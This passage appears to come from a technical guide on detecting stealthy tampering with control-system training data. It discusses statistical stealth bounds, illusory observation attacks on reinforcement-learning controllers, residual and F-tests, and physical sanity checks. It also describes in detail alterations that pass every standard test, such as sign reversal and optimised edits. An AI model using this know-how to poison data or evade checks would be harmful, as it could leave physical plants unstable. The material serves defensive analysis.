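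Suppose an alteration makes the vessel's temperature rise by 0.01 degrees more per step than the plant's equation predicts. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, so the mean of the residuals shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, a shift of δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats per sample, which is 0.005 here.

The miss rate is the share of altered datasets that raise no alarm. An alarm that sounds at random on 5 percent of datasets has a miss rate of 0.95, and for any such guess the false-alarm and miss rates add up to 1. Patil and colleagues give two lower limits on this sum, which hold for every test anyone could devise:

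false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½e^(−D)

The best test compares the probability of the data under the two distributions, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For a constant shift, this amounts to averaging the residuals and raising an alarm if the average is too high. Its exact error rates are easy to compute:

| Independent samples | Total divergence in nats | Lower limit on the sum of error rates | Sum for the best test |
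|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best test detects 26 percent of altered datasets with 100 samples and 99.8 percent of those with 2,000. Whether this alteration is stealthy therefore depends on how much data the defender has.

The lower limits are close to the true values when the divergence is small but nearly useless when it is large. With 2,000 samples, the limit is 0.00002, less than a thousandth of what the best test achieves. Patil and colleagues also caution that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of stealth for records of limited length.

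The calculation also favours the defender by making two assumptions that may not hold for a real check. It assumes that the tester knows both distributions, including what the attacker did, whereas a real tester has to look for many possible alterations at once. It also assumes that the samples are independent. The residuals of the true equation are independent, but a plant's readings are not. In the standard experiment, the vessel's temperatures keep 90 percent of their value from one step to the next, so 2,000 readings are worth only about 105 independent ones for detecting a shift in the average temperature.

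Definitions based on this distance limit either the total or the amount per step. Bai and colleagues limit the amount per step, so an attack with 0.005 nats per step counts as equally stealthy at every length, even though 2,000 steps are enough to expose it. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) criticises such definitions for this reason and requires a limit that holds for all time. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) takes the same position and states the limit as the most that any detector can gain over random guessing.

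A limit on the total is better for stored data because the defender can test the whole file at once. To keep the total at 0.5 nats over 2,000 samples, the attacker would have to reduce the shift from 0.1 to about 0.022 standard deviations. A longer record would require an even smaller shift.

Bai and colleagues also identify two ways an attack adds to the divergence. It can give the residuals the wrong distribution, for example one with too large a variance, or it can make them correlated with earlier residuals. A check that measures only the size of the residuals will miss an attack that changes only their correlations.

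### Identical distributions

If altered and clean data have exactly the same distribution, the divergence is zero, and any test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 1, no matter how many records it uses. Bai and colleagues call such an attack strictly stealthy.

Whether an attack meets the stealth condition depends on which data the comparison includes. Russo considers a plant much like the vessel, with random inputs, and replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. No test of the inputs alone can detect this. But the new inputs are unrelated to the recorded states, so the estimated effect of the input approaches zero as the record grows, which someone who examined inputs and states together could notice.

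Bai and colleagues study an attacker who falsifies the commands sent to a linear plant but not the sensor readings, and they measure harm by the error of the controller's predictions. They prove that a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm in this setting, though one who accepts being slightly detectable can do a little. With one sensor and a detectability limit of 0.005 nats per step, their formula allows the mean squared prediction error to rise by at most about 15 percent of the normal variance of the prediction residual.

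The result does not extend to an attacker who controls the readings the controller receives. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines how much harm such an attacker can do without being detected. It cites the Stuxnet malware, which fed recorded readings to an industrial control panel.

### Illusory attacks on live readings

Franzmeyer and colleagues study an attacker who can replace each sensor observation before it reaches a trained controller. An illusory attack minimizes the controller's expected reward while keeping the KL divergence between the normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions at or below a limit ε. A perfect illusory attack changes the observations but keeps the divergence at zero.

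The paper's simplest example has two states and a single decision. The plant starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. The correct action gives a reward of 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action gives 0. (These rewards reproduce the expected returns in the paper.) Without an attack, the controller's expected return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.

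An attacker who always reports the opposite state reduces the controller's expected reward to 0. But over 100 runs the controller would then see state 1 about 67 times instead of 33, which is easy to notice. In the perfect illusory attack, the attacker always reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and reports state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. The controller still sees state 1 a third of the time. It earns a reward only when the plant is in state 2 and the attacker reports this correctly, so its expected reward is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/6, compared with 0 under the detectable attack.

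This works only if the controller never receives its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller infers the reward from its observations, which the attacker controls. One measurement of the outcome that the attacker could not alter would reveal that the average had dropped from 1 to 1/6. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that hardening observation channels against interference will be fundamentally important. They also proved that some tasks allow no perfect illusory attack.

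They then tested the idea on four simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and moving two kinds of robot forward. A detector trained on normal runs gave every step an anomaly score. A rule that adds up excess scores over time raised the alarm, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 3 percent per run. Each cell of the table gives the controller's average reward, followed by the share of runs that raised an alarm:

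| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Running robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopping robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

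The conventional and learned attacks in the table had the same limit on the size of each change, so size again does not explain which ones the detector caught. The perfect attacks raised alarms about as often as clean runs, as the theory predicts. They did severe damage on three tasks but much less on the hopping robot.

The learned attacks are harder to interpret. Franzmeyer and colleagues controlled the divergence exactly only in the two-state example, and *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact calculation to only two time steps. For the four larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues penalised the gap between each false observation and the one the plant's dynamics would predict, and they adjusted the limit to the detector's sensitivity. The results therefore show only that the attacks escaped this detector. On the running robot, the attacked runs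 raised no alarms, while clean runs raised some. The false observations may have followed the expected dynamics too closely, in which case an alarm for unusually low scores might have caught them.

Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked as suspicious 34 percent of normal videos, 32 percent of videos with a learned illusory attack and more than 80 percent of videos with a conventional attack. The study was small, and an operator who has watched one plant for years might do better than these participants, who were new to the systems. Still, the result suggests that a normal-looking plot is not enough reason to approve data.

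### What carries over to stored data

Some of this applies directly to training records. Changes that are consistent with the plant's dynamics are harder to notice than changes that violate them, whatever their size. Data from a channel the attacker can't reach can expose an alteration even when the altered data is internally consistent. Defenders also have more time to check stored data, because they don't have to decide during a run whether to shut down the plant.

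The main result does not carry over to data poisoning. A perfect illusory attack does harm because the attacker keeps feeding false readings to the controller while the real plant behaves differently. An attacker who only poisons training data can affect the plant only through the controller that the designer builds from that data. If the altered records had exactly the same joint distribution of inputs, states and rewards as clean records from the real plant, the resulting controllers would also have the same distribution as those built from clean records, and would fail no more often.

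The bound on error rates extends this to distributions that differ slightly. Suppose that clean records lead to an unstable loop once in 1,000 times, and altered records half the time. Someone who knew the real plant could test a record by designing a controller from it and raising an alarm if that controller would make the plant unstable. The false-alarm rate would be 0.001 and the miss rate 0.5. These add up to about 0.5, so the divergence must be at least about 0.5 nats. Someone who knows the plant can therefore detect poisoning that does this much harm at least some of the time.

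However, the designer is collecting data because the plant is not fully known. The reversed temperatures are far from anything the real vessel would produce, with a divergence of 50 nats per step, but they have exactly the same distribution as clean data from a plant whose "heater" cools. A designer who considers both plants possible cannot tell from the file which one produced it. Shinohara and colleagues prove more generally that no detector can certify from unprotected data alone that the data has not been poisoned. In this example, knowing from outside the file that the heater warms the vessel is enough to reject the record.

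## Testing the recorded signals and the model's errors

Knowledge from outside the file can be mistaken, so Russo recommends combining it with statistical tests that don't depend on it. An analyst would normally check single signals first, then compare the inputs with the temperatures, and examine the fitted model's errors last. The single-signal checks come first because they find a stuck thermometer in seconds, and it would otherwise distort the later tests in confusing ways.

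### Range, rate and stuck-value checks

Engineers designed most of these checks to catch faulty sensors. IOOS (2020), the US Integrated Ocean Observing System, publishes exact rules for ocean temperature and salinity data. After confirming that each reading arrived on time, an operator can apply four rules that suit the vessel equally well:

| Check | Flags a reading x(t) if |
|---|---|
| Range | it lies outside the sensor's span, or outside a narrower range set by the operator |
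| Spike | it differs from the average of x(t−1) and x(t+1) by more than a threshold |
| Rate | it differs from x(t−1) by more than, say, three standard deviations of recent readings |
| Stuck value | it equals the previous readings, within a small tolerance, several times in a row |

The thresholds have to come from outside the file. If the analyst sets them to the highest and lowest values in the file, no value can fall outside them, even if it was altered.

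On the vessel, a limit of three standard deviations of the readings allows a change of about 3.5 degrees in one step, although the temperature rarely moves by more than 1.5 degrees. A limit of 1.5 degrees would make the check more sensitive but would also flag about one reading in every clean 200-step experiment. According to IOOS, a failed rate check does not show which of the two readings is wrong.

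These checks can do surprisingly well against crude tampering. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) built four basic detectors for live industrial data, including ones for range, rate and stuck values. On four standard datasets, these detectors found more attacks than the average complex detector in the literature, partly because many of the attacks push a value far outside its normal range or hold it still for hours. Someone altering stored data can easily avoid doing either. The change described earlier, which moves a typical reading by 0.07 degrees and makes the heater look 6 percent stronger, passes all four checks. A slow drift might pass too, since IOOS warns that automated real-time checks most likely cannot detect one.

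### Outliers and leverage

Least squares does not give every row the same influence. A row's leverage measures how strongly its own next state pulls the fit towards itself. With one state and one input, it is

h = (Suu·x² − 2Sxu·x·u + Sxx·u²) / (Sxx·Suu − Sxu²),

where Sxx, Suu and Sxu are the sums of squares and products from the least-squares calculation. In the four-step table these were 3.705, 4.00 and −1.00, which gives the rows leverages of 0.70, 0.67, 0.32 and 0.31. Leverages always add up to the number of estimated coefficients for each state variable, here two.

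High leverage can hide a false value. The first row has leverage h = 0.70, so if someone raises the next state in that row alone by 1 degree, the fit moves towards the false value and the row's residual changes by only 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 degrees. Analysts therefore divide each residual by s√(1 − h), where s is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of 200 clean rows will have a scaled residual larger than 3.7 in size.

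A test on leverage needs a high threshold to avoid flagging many clean rows. The average leverage in the standard experiment is 2/200 = 0.01, and a common rule of thumb flags any row above three times the average, or 0.03. With normally distributed inputs, about ten of the 200 clean rows would exceed this limit. With a limit of 0.08, only about 5 percent of clean experiments would have any row flagged.

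Both measures flag rows that stand out, so they work best against a few large changes. Leverage doesn't depend on the next states, so it can't detect changes to them. It also stays the same if someone applies the same reversible linear transformation to every row's state and input. For example, reversing the sign of all the vessel's temperatures, or doubling them, leaves every row's leverage unchanged.

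### The distribution of the input

The designer of an experiment usually chooses the inputs at random from a known distribution, so the analyst can check the recorded inputs against that distribution. If the vessel's 200 inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with 200 degrees of freedom and lies between 163 and 241 in 95 percent of clean experiments.

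This sum tests only the overall size of the inputs, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares their whole distribution with the expected one. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values v, between the share of recorded inputs below v and the expected share. With 200 inputs, a gap above 0.096 raises an alarm at the 5 percent level.

Unlike the previous two tests, a whiteness test depends on the order of the inputs, because it checks whether earlier inputs help to predict later ones. The analyst multiplies each input by the one τ steps later, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared inputs. For independent inputs, the result should lie within about ±1.96/√T, or ±0.14 for T = 200 steps.

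These tests catch clumsy edits such as deleted extremes, repeated blocks or rescaled inputs. They don't apply to ordinary production data, where the controller chooses each input based on the current temperature. They also miss the attack described earlier that replaces the inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. If the designer kept the seed of the random number generator, the analyst can regenerate the original sequence and compare it with the recorded inputs value by value.

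### Whether the input explains the state

Fresh random inputs have no connection with the recorded temperatures, and the partial F-test measures that connection. The analyst fits the model twice, once without the input and once with it. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two sums of squared residuals, n the number of state variables, m the number of inputs and T the number of steps. Russo's statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/(nm)] / [S₂/(T − n(n+m) − 1)].

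The F statistic divides the reduction in error from including the input by the error that remains, each per degree of freedom. If the input has no effect and the noise is normal, the statistic follows an F distribution, with values near 1.

Russo simulated the plant x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) + w(t), with inputs and noise of standard deviation 1, and replaced the recorded inputs with fresh noise:

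| Samples | F, clean data | F, replaced inputs | 5 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 30 | 7.35 | 0.45 | 4.7 or 4.2 |
| 100 | 29.05 | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 233.35 | 0.15 | 3.9 |

On clean data, the statistic grows as the record gets longer because evidence of a real effect accumulates, but when the inputs have been replaced, there is no effect to detect. For the smallest experiment, Russo's figure caption gives 15 samples, but the plot and an appendix table give 30.

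The designer varied the heater to measure its effect, so the F-test is expected to reject the hypothesis of "no effect". A failure to reject it is therefore the warning sign, unlike in most uses of an F-test, where rejection is the notable result.

This reversal also swaps the two error rates. If someone replaces every input, the hypothesis of no effect is true, but a test at the 5 percent level still rejects it 5 percent of the time, so the miss rate is 5 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean experiments in which the test does not detect the input's effect. It depends on the noise, the strength of the input and the number of samples. In Russo's example, about a quarter of clean experiments with 30 samples would raise a false alarm.

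When Russo increased the standard deviation of the noise to 10, clean data gave statistics of 0.07, 0.82 and 0.84, all far below the thresholds. At this noise level, about 65 percent of clean experiments with 1,000 samples would still fail to reject, although Russo suggests that this many samples are enough to detect a difference. Reducing this share to 5 percent would take about 5,200 samples. Before using the test, an analyst should calculate how often a clean experiment would pass it.

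The vessel has much less noise, so a clean 200-step experiment gives an F-statistic of around 5,000 and false alarms are practically impossible. But the test detects only whether the input has some effect. If someone replaces half of the inputs, the statistic is still about 63, although the heater looks half as strong as it is. In a plant with several inputs, one genuine input can also hide a false one, so the analyst should test each input separately.

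### Residual size

Replacing half of the vessel's inputs also raises the variance of the model's residuals from 0.01 to about 0.2, because the model can no longer account for the effect of the true inputs. A test of residual size would catch this immediately.

If the noise is normal with known variance σ², the sum of squared residuals divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution. For one state variable, the distribution has T − n − m degrees of freedom, or 198 for the vessel. Dividing the sum of squares by 198 should give a value between 0.0081 and 0.0121 in 95 percent of clean datasets. With several state variables, the test must account for the noise covariance, as Tsuboi and colleagues do in their score. Russo proposes testing both ends of the range, which can also detect forged data that follow the model too closely.

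Tampering that is independent of the noise cannot lower the expected size of the residuals. Let Δx and Δu be the changes to the recorded temperatures and inputs. The false record satisfies the plant's equation with w(t) replaced by w(t) + d(t), where

d(t) = Δx(t+1) − 0.9Δx(t) − 0.5Δu(t).

In the sum of squared errors, the noise contributes the same expected amount as before, the tampering contributes an amount that cannot be negative, and their product averages to zero, so tampering cannot lower the expected sum. Each next state still contains the fresh noise from its own step, and if the attacker altered the data without knowing that noise, nothing else in the row can predict it.

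Suppose someone adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.033 degrees to every temperature. Each error enters two residuals, so the residual variance rises by (1 + 0.81) × 0.033², or about 0.002. That is an increase of a fifth, which a test at the 5 percent significance level detects 58 percent of the time.

The rule can fail when the attacker has seen the data. The recorded temperatures contain the noise, so a change calculated from them can partly cancel it. The product term then no longer averages to zero and can be negative. Even multiplying every temperature by 0.95 breaks the rule, because it shrinks the noise along with the rest of the signal and lowers the residual variance to 0.009. Russo considers independence more plausible when the attacker has limited access or reuses changes calculated for another dataset. The simulations suggested that the test can still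 detect some attackers who use the data.

The noise variance must also come from a trusted source, such as an earlier experiment, because a value estimated from the same file would match the residuals by construction. If the analyst knows only that the variance is between 0.008 and 0.012, the upper threshold has to rise from 0.0117 to 0.014 to keep false alarms at 5 percent in the worst case. The chance of catching the random errors described above then falls from 58 percent to about 5 percent.

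### Residual correlation over time

Testing whether successive residuals are correlated doesn't require the noise variance. With clean data and a correct linear model, they should be nearly uncorrelated. Tampering with temperatures tends to make the residuals correlated, because each altered reading appears in two rows. An error of +0.07 in a reading raises one residual by 0.07 and lowers the next by 0.063.

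The residual correlation at lag τ is

r(τ) = Σ e(t)e(t+τ) / Σ e(t)²,

where e(t) is the residual. Sample correlations are never exactly zero, as the software company NI explains, so an analyst checks whether they fall within a confidence range. A portmanteau test combines several lags in one number. Grigoletto and Lisi (2026), in *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests in the Presence of Simple, Mixed, and Multiple Seasonal*, review the most common versions. The Box-Pierce statistic is T times the sum of the squared correlations. The Ljung-Box statistic is more accurate for records of practical length:

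Q = T(T+2) Σ r(τ)²/(T−τ), summed over lags 1 to k.

For the time-series models that Grigoletto and Lisi consider, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of lags minus the number of estimated parameters. For the vessel, with ten lags, the 5 percent threshold is between 17 and 18, depending on the correction for the estimated parameters.

Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.07 on every temperature produce a correlation of about −0.23 at lag 1 and none at longer lags. A test of lag 1 alone detects this about 90 percent of the time, but a test of ten lags detects it only about 60 percent of the time, because the other nine lags add only chance variation. Grigoletto and Lisi likewise report earlier work that found better results with few lags. However, in the simulations in *Diagnostic Checking in Multivariate ARMA Models With Dependent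 Errors Using Normalized Residual* (2024), the standard tests could not be applied with one or two lags, and a modified version controlled false alarms better.

Russo's general formula instead sums over all lags to the end of the record, using weights like those of Box and Pierce. This would make the test nearly useless on the vessel. Long lags have few pairs of residuals to compare, so the statistic would average about 100 on clean data, far below the formula's threshold of about 232.

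A companion test checks whether the residuals are correlated with past inputs. MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis?* treats it as the second half of a standard residual analysis. Least squares forces the correlation with the current input to zero, so only correlations with earlier inputs are informative. If the temperature log runs one step late, for example, the residuals have a correlation of 0.98 with the previous input. Several other tests would also flag the data, but this one shows that the clock is the likely cause.

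The correlation tests assume that the noise itself is uncorrelated. A draught that cools the vessel for several steps would violate this assumption and raise an alarm without any tampering. Testing is also harder in plants with many sensors, because 30 residual series have 900 correlations at every lag. *An adaptive $L_2$-type test for high-dimensional white noise* (2026) shows that an earlier test for such data can raise too many false alarms when its assumptions fail.

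### Passing all the tests at once

Four alterations of the standard vessel experiment produce different patterns of alarms. The table assumes tests at the 5 percent significance level, known noise variance and a residual correlation test at lag 1. "No" means the alteration adds few or no alarms to those expected on clean data.

| Check | One reading raised by 1 degree | Random errors of 0.07 degrees | All inputs replaced | All temperatures reversed |
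|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate | No | No | No | No |
| Leverage | No | No | No | No |
| Scaled residual of each row | Yes | No | No | No |
| Input distribution and whiteness | No | No | No | No |
| Partial F-test | No | No | Yes | No |
| Residual size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Residual correlation | Usually | Usually | No | No |

Russo's two larger experiments show that detection depends heavily on which tests the attacker tries to pass. Both used a simulated plant with four state variables, one random input and noise of standard deviation 0.1. In the first, with 200 samples, the attack made the residuals as large as possible within a limit on the total size of the changes. The residual-size test detected it easily even when the changes were small. This is good evidence that small changes can be conspicuous, but the attack was easy to detect because it maximised the quantity that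 the test measures.

The second experiment used 500 samples and an attack that directly targeted the estimates. Russo limited the relative change in the inputs and states, the residual size, the F-statistic and the residual correlation at each of 25 lags. With every limit at 5 percent, the average error in the estimated state matrix A was about 2. An error this large can misplace the predicted next state by up to twice the length of the current state vector. The impact was more than double that of the first attack at the same limit on the size of the changes, yet the indicators showed nothing unusual. Leverage did not differ from that in clean data at any limit Russo tried.

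This is partly because the attack could change 2,504 numbers in the record, and only 29 limits restricted them. That left much freedom to move the 20 estimated coefficients, and a thirtieth limit of the same kind would remove little of it. The limits were also close to chance variation. In clean records of this length, the total squared residual varies by about 3 percent, so a change of 5 percent is hard to recognise in a single dataset.

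The experiment covered only ten datasets from one plant, and Russo kept the most damaging of ten attacks on each. Russo compared the indicators with their clean values but did not report how often a fixed threshold would have raised an alarm. Russo also did not design a controller from the false estimates, so the experiment does not show how often the loop would have become unstable. At the looser limits, the average residual tended to fall while the number of peaks increased, and a test of individual residuals might catch this pattern. An engineer who knows the plant might also reject such a large error in A. Still, the result shows that the estimates can be wrong even when the standard indicators reveal no problem.

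### Thresholds and false alarms across many tests

The thresholds above come from theory, which assumes normal noise and a linear plant. If these assumptions are doubtful, an analyst can compare the file with trusted clean experiments instead. The p-value is then

(1 + number of clean experiments that score at least as high) / (1 + number of clean experiments).

This is an example of conformal inference. *Beyond Validity* (2026) explains that the method can turn any anomaly score into a valid p-value, provided that a clean file is exchangeable with the reference experiments, meaning that nothing systematic sets it apart from them. Reference experiments from winter, for example, may not suit a file from summer. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of reference experiments, and with 19 it is 5 percent.

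Running every test at the 5 percent significance level would flag far too many clean datasets. Grigoletto and Lisi object to testing different groups of lags separately because the overall significance level is then no longer well defined. They recommend a single joint test of all the relevant lags.

The simplest remedy for tests that cannot be merged is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the total rate is 5 percent and there are ten tests, each gets 0.5 percent. The correction works however the tests depend on one another, but it reduces each test's power. The residual-size test would then detect a 20 percent increase in variance only 25 percent of the time, down from 58 percent.

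An analyst choosing which sensors or rows to investigate can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for this purpose. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and flags the first k p-values.

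Suppose that ten sensors give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.04 and six values above 0.1. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, the first four Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags three sensors. Bonferroni would flag only the first. If no sensor has been altered, Benjamini-Hochberg raises one or more false alarms at most 5 percent of the time.

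That guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a specific technical sense. Conformal p-values based on the same clean experiments meet this condition, but different tests on the same residuals may not. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which covers any form of dependence. The correction divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests, and would flag only the first sensor in the example.

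None of these corrections work for the partial F-test, because it raises an alarm when its p-value is high. The analyst should set the test's false-alarm rate separately, based on the noise level and the length of the experiment, and count that rate towards the total.

An analyst who chooses the tests after seeing the results has a lower chance of catching tampering than the reported threshold implies. This happens, for example, when someone tries portmanteau tests with 5, 10, 15 and 20 lags and reports only the most reassuring result. The analyst should therefore write down the tests, lags and thresholds before anyone opens the file.

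## Comparing the plant the data describe with the real one

None of the tests of the signals and the residuals detected the reversal of every recorded temperature. Those tests can show that no linear plant is likely to have produced a file, but the reversed file fits a linear plant well, although it is the wrong plant. An analyst can notice this only by comparing the plant that fits the data with what engineers know about the real vessel.

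### A perfect fit to the wrong plant

The four recorded steps used earlier for least squares show why the fit stays perfect. With every temperature reversed, they become:

| x(t) | u(t) | x(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 1 | −1.45 |
| −1.45 | −1 | −0.75 |
| −0.75 | −1 | −0.20 |
| −0.20 | 1 | −0.65 |

The sum of the squared states is still 3.705, and the sum of the products of next state and state is still 2.8175, because two minus signs cancel. Only the sums that multiply a temperature by an input change sign. The two equations are now

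3.705a + 1.00b = 2.8175
1.00a + 4.00b = −1.15

and their solution is a = 0.899 and b = −0.512. Each residual has the same size as before and the opposite sign, so any score built from squares or products of residuals gives exactly the same number.

A designer who trusts this file chooses u = +0.8x, and the real closed loop then multiplies any deviation by 1.3 at each step. A simulation based on the file predicts that a deviation of 1 degree will shrink to a thousandth of a degree in ten steps. On the real vessel it grows to about 14 degrees, because the controller turns the heater up when the contents are already too hot.

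An engineer who knows that the heater warms the vessel knows that b is positive, and can tell that chance doesn't explain an estimate of −0.5. In the standard 200-step experiment, the estimate of b has a typical error of 0.007, so −0.5 is about 70 typical errors below zero.

A reversed sign can have an innocent cause. Some control software stores the target minus the measurement instead of the measurement minus the target, which reverses the sign of every such value even in a file no one has tampered with. If the running controller uses the same convention, a gain of +0.8 is correct. The analyst should therefore check which convention the file and the controller each use before suspecting an intruder.

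### Changes that a residual score misses

Tsuboi and colleagues worked out how far this blind spot extends for the Mahalanobis score, which measures residuals relative to the noise. They considered every alteration of the form

x̃(t) = T(t)x(t) + c(t),

where x(t) is the true state, x̃(t) is the recorded one, and the matrix T(t) and the offset c(t) may differ from step to step. They proved that the score stays the same for every possible record if and only if three conditions hold:

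- T is the same invertible matrix at every step, and c is always zero.
- TᵀΣ⁻¹T = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. In words, T doesn't change the size of any residual relative to the noise.
- A state matrix A fits the designer's prior knowledge exactly when TAT⁻¹ does.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about B and does not know A well enough to predict exactly what it does to any state. It also needs a technical condition that is usually met by common kinds of knowledge, such as an interval for each coefficient of A. The altered record then looks like clean data from a plant with the matrices TAT⁻¹ and TB in place of A and B.

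For the vessel, T is a single number whose square must be 1, so reversal is the only such change. A constant offset, a drift or a change of scale would each alter the score for at least some records. Plants with more state variables allow more changes that leave the score unaltered. With four state variables, T can vary continuously in six independent ways.

Some of these changes look like ordinary clerical errors. Suppose a second vessel receives heat from the first, and only the first has a heater:

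x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 0.5u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₁(t) + 0.8x₂(t)

If the noise is equally large in both vessels and uncorrelated, swapping the two temperature columns leaves the score unchanged, even though the file then describes a plant whose heater is in the second vessel. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in one vessel and 0.3 in the other, the same swap would more than quadruple the score.

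The swap does little harm here. A designer who meant to apply a gain of −0.8 to the first vessel would apply it to the second, and the spectral radius would be 0.87 instead of 0.80. Not every change the score misses is dangerous, so an attacker still has to find a dangerous one.

### What the suspension test shows

The simulated vehicle suspension has four state variables and two inputs. The damaging change that Tsuboi and colleagues found for it, mentioned earlier, raised the spectral radius from 0.924 to 2.674 and left the score practically at zero. At the higher spectral radius, the fastest-growing motion increases more than sevenfold in two steps.

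The experiment used only 15 time steps and no noise. Without noise, any genuine record of a linear plant has a score of zero, so the near-zero score confirms the theorem but adds no separate evidence. The theorem also covers noisy records, so adding noise would not help the score detect the change, but the simulation does not show how much noise would affect the damage. The attacker knew the plant, the design method, the score and the noise covariance. The designer treated every possible A and B as plausible, although most engineers working on a suspension would know more about it than that.

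The attack also needed large changes. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised the size of the change in their search, the damage fell quickly:

| Total size of the change | Spectral radius of the real loop |
|---|---|
| 23.17 | 2.674 |
| 20.60 | 2.123 |
| 15.55 | 1.657 |
| 8.99 | 0.990 |
| 5.84 | 0.955 |
| 4.23 | 0.950 |

The size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. At a size of 8.99, the loop was still barely stable. Sasahara's attack, which reached 1.143, needed a change of only 1.46 but raised the score from almost zero to about 3,000. In this example, the only harmful changes that did not show in the residuals were large. The search can get stuck before it finds the worst change of a given size, so 8.99 is not a safe limit even for this suspension.

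### Knowledge that exposes a false plant

Engineers often know that a plant is stable without control, or how fast its slowest motion dies out. Neither fact helps detect the changes just described, because TAT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A and therefore the same spectral radius. Knowing that A is symmetric does not help either if the noise has the same variance in every state variable and is uncorrelated between them.

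Checking individual coefficients is more useful, but it does not detect every change. Swapping the two thermometers moves the coefficient 0.9 to a different place in A, which an engineer who knows the first vessel's cooling rate could notice. Reversing all the states leaves A unchanged, so the engineer could not detect it even by knowing A exactly. Detecting it requires knowing something about B, such as the sign of the heater's effect, and the theorem assumes that the designer has no such knowledge.

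An interval for each coefficient protects less than the theorem suggests. The theorem requires T to turn every permitted A into another permitted one, because the attacker has to escape detection on records not yet seen. An attacker who has already seen the stored file needs only one false plant that falls within the intervals, and wide intervals contain many.

Knowledge of signs is easy to obtain and often reliable. Researchers use it to constrain neural networks that predict building temperatures. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) requires that more heating power at any step raise the predicted temperature at every later step, and sets similar requirements for the outside temperature, the temperature of a neighbouring room and heat from the sun. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) sets such conditions for every zone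 of a building and notes that similar rules suit other fields. For a linear plant like the two vessels, the corresponding rule is that no coefficient in A or B may be negative. Sivaranjani and colleagues recommend imposing this property, called monotonicity, on fitted models, along with others such as conservation of energy and dissipativity, which limits how much energy a plant can give out relative to what it has stored and received.

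Engineers may also know which inputs act on which states without knowing how strongly. *SIMBa* (2023), which describes a method for fitting models to data, gives this example. In the two-vessel plant, the heater has no direct effect on the second vessel, so the model's coefficient for that effect should be zero. Checking that one coefficient is enough to detect the swapped thermometers.

A check on how strongly a plant responds to its inputs should set a lower limit as well as an upper one. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, Anand (2025) studied a designer whose main check is an upper limit on the size of the recorded states relative to the inputs. Anand proved that, however strict the limit, there is a false record that stays below it and allows the design program to return an unstable controller. This is possible because a record of a plant that barely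 reacts to its inputs always stays below the limit. In an example with 16 steps, the false readings lay in the same range as the true ones.

The vessel has the same weakness. In the standard experiment, its temperatures vary about 1.2 times as much as the inputs. A false record that makes b look like 0.1 lowers this ratio to about 0.3 and leads to the gain of −4 and the growing swings described earlier. No upper limit on the ratio would flag such a record, but a lower limit of 0.6 would.

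For a plant that settles by itself, the lower limit matters more, because underestimating the heater's effect leads to a controller that is too strong, while overestimating it only leads to a weak one. An unstable plant also needs the upper limit, because a weak controller may fail to stabilize it.

Basic physics can often supply both limits. Suppose the vessel holds 55 kilograms of water, one unit of heater power is 2 kilowatts and one time step is a minute. A unit of power then adds 120 kilojoules per step, and warming the water by 1 degree takes 230 kilojoules, so b can't be much more than 0.52. It will be a little less because the vessel's wall has to warm up too. With some allowance for the heater's rating, an engineer might write down a range of 0.40 to 0.55 before seeing any data.

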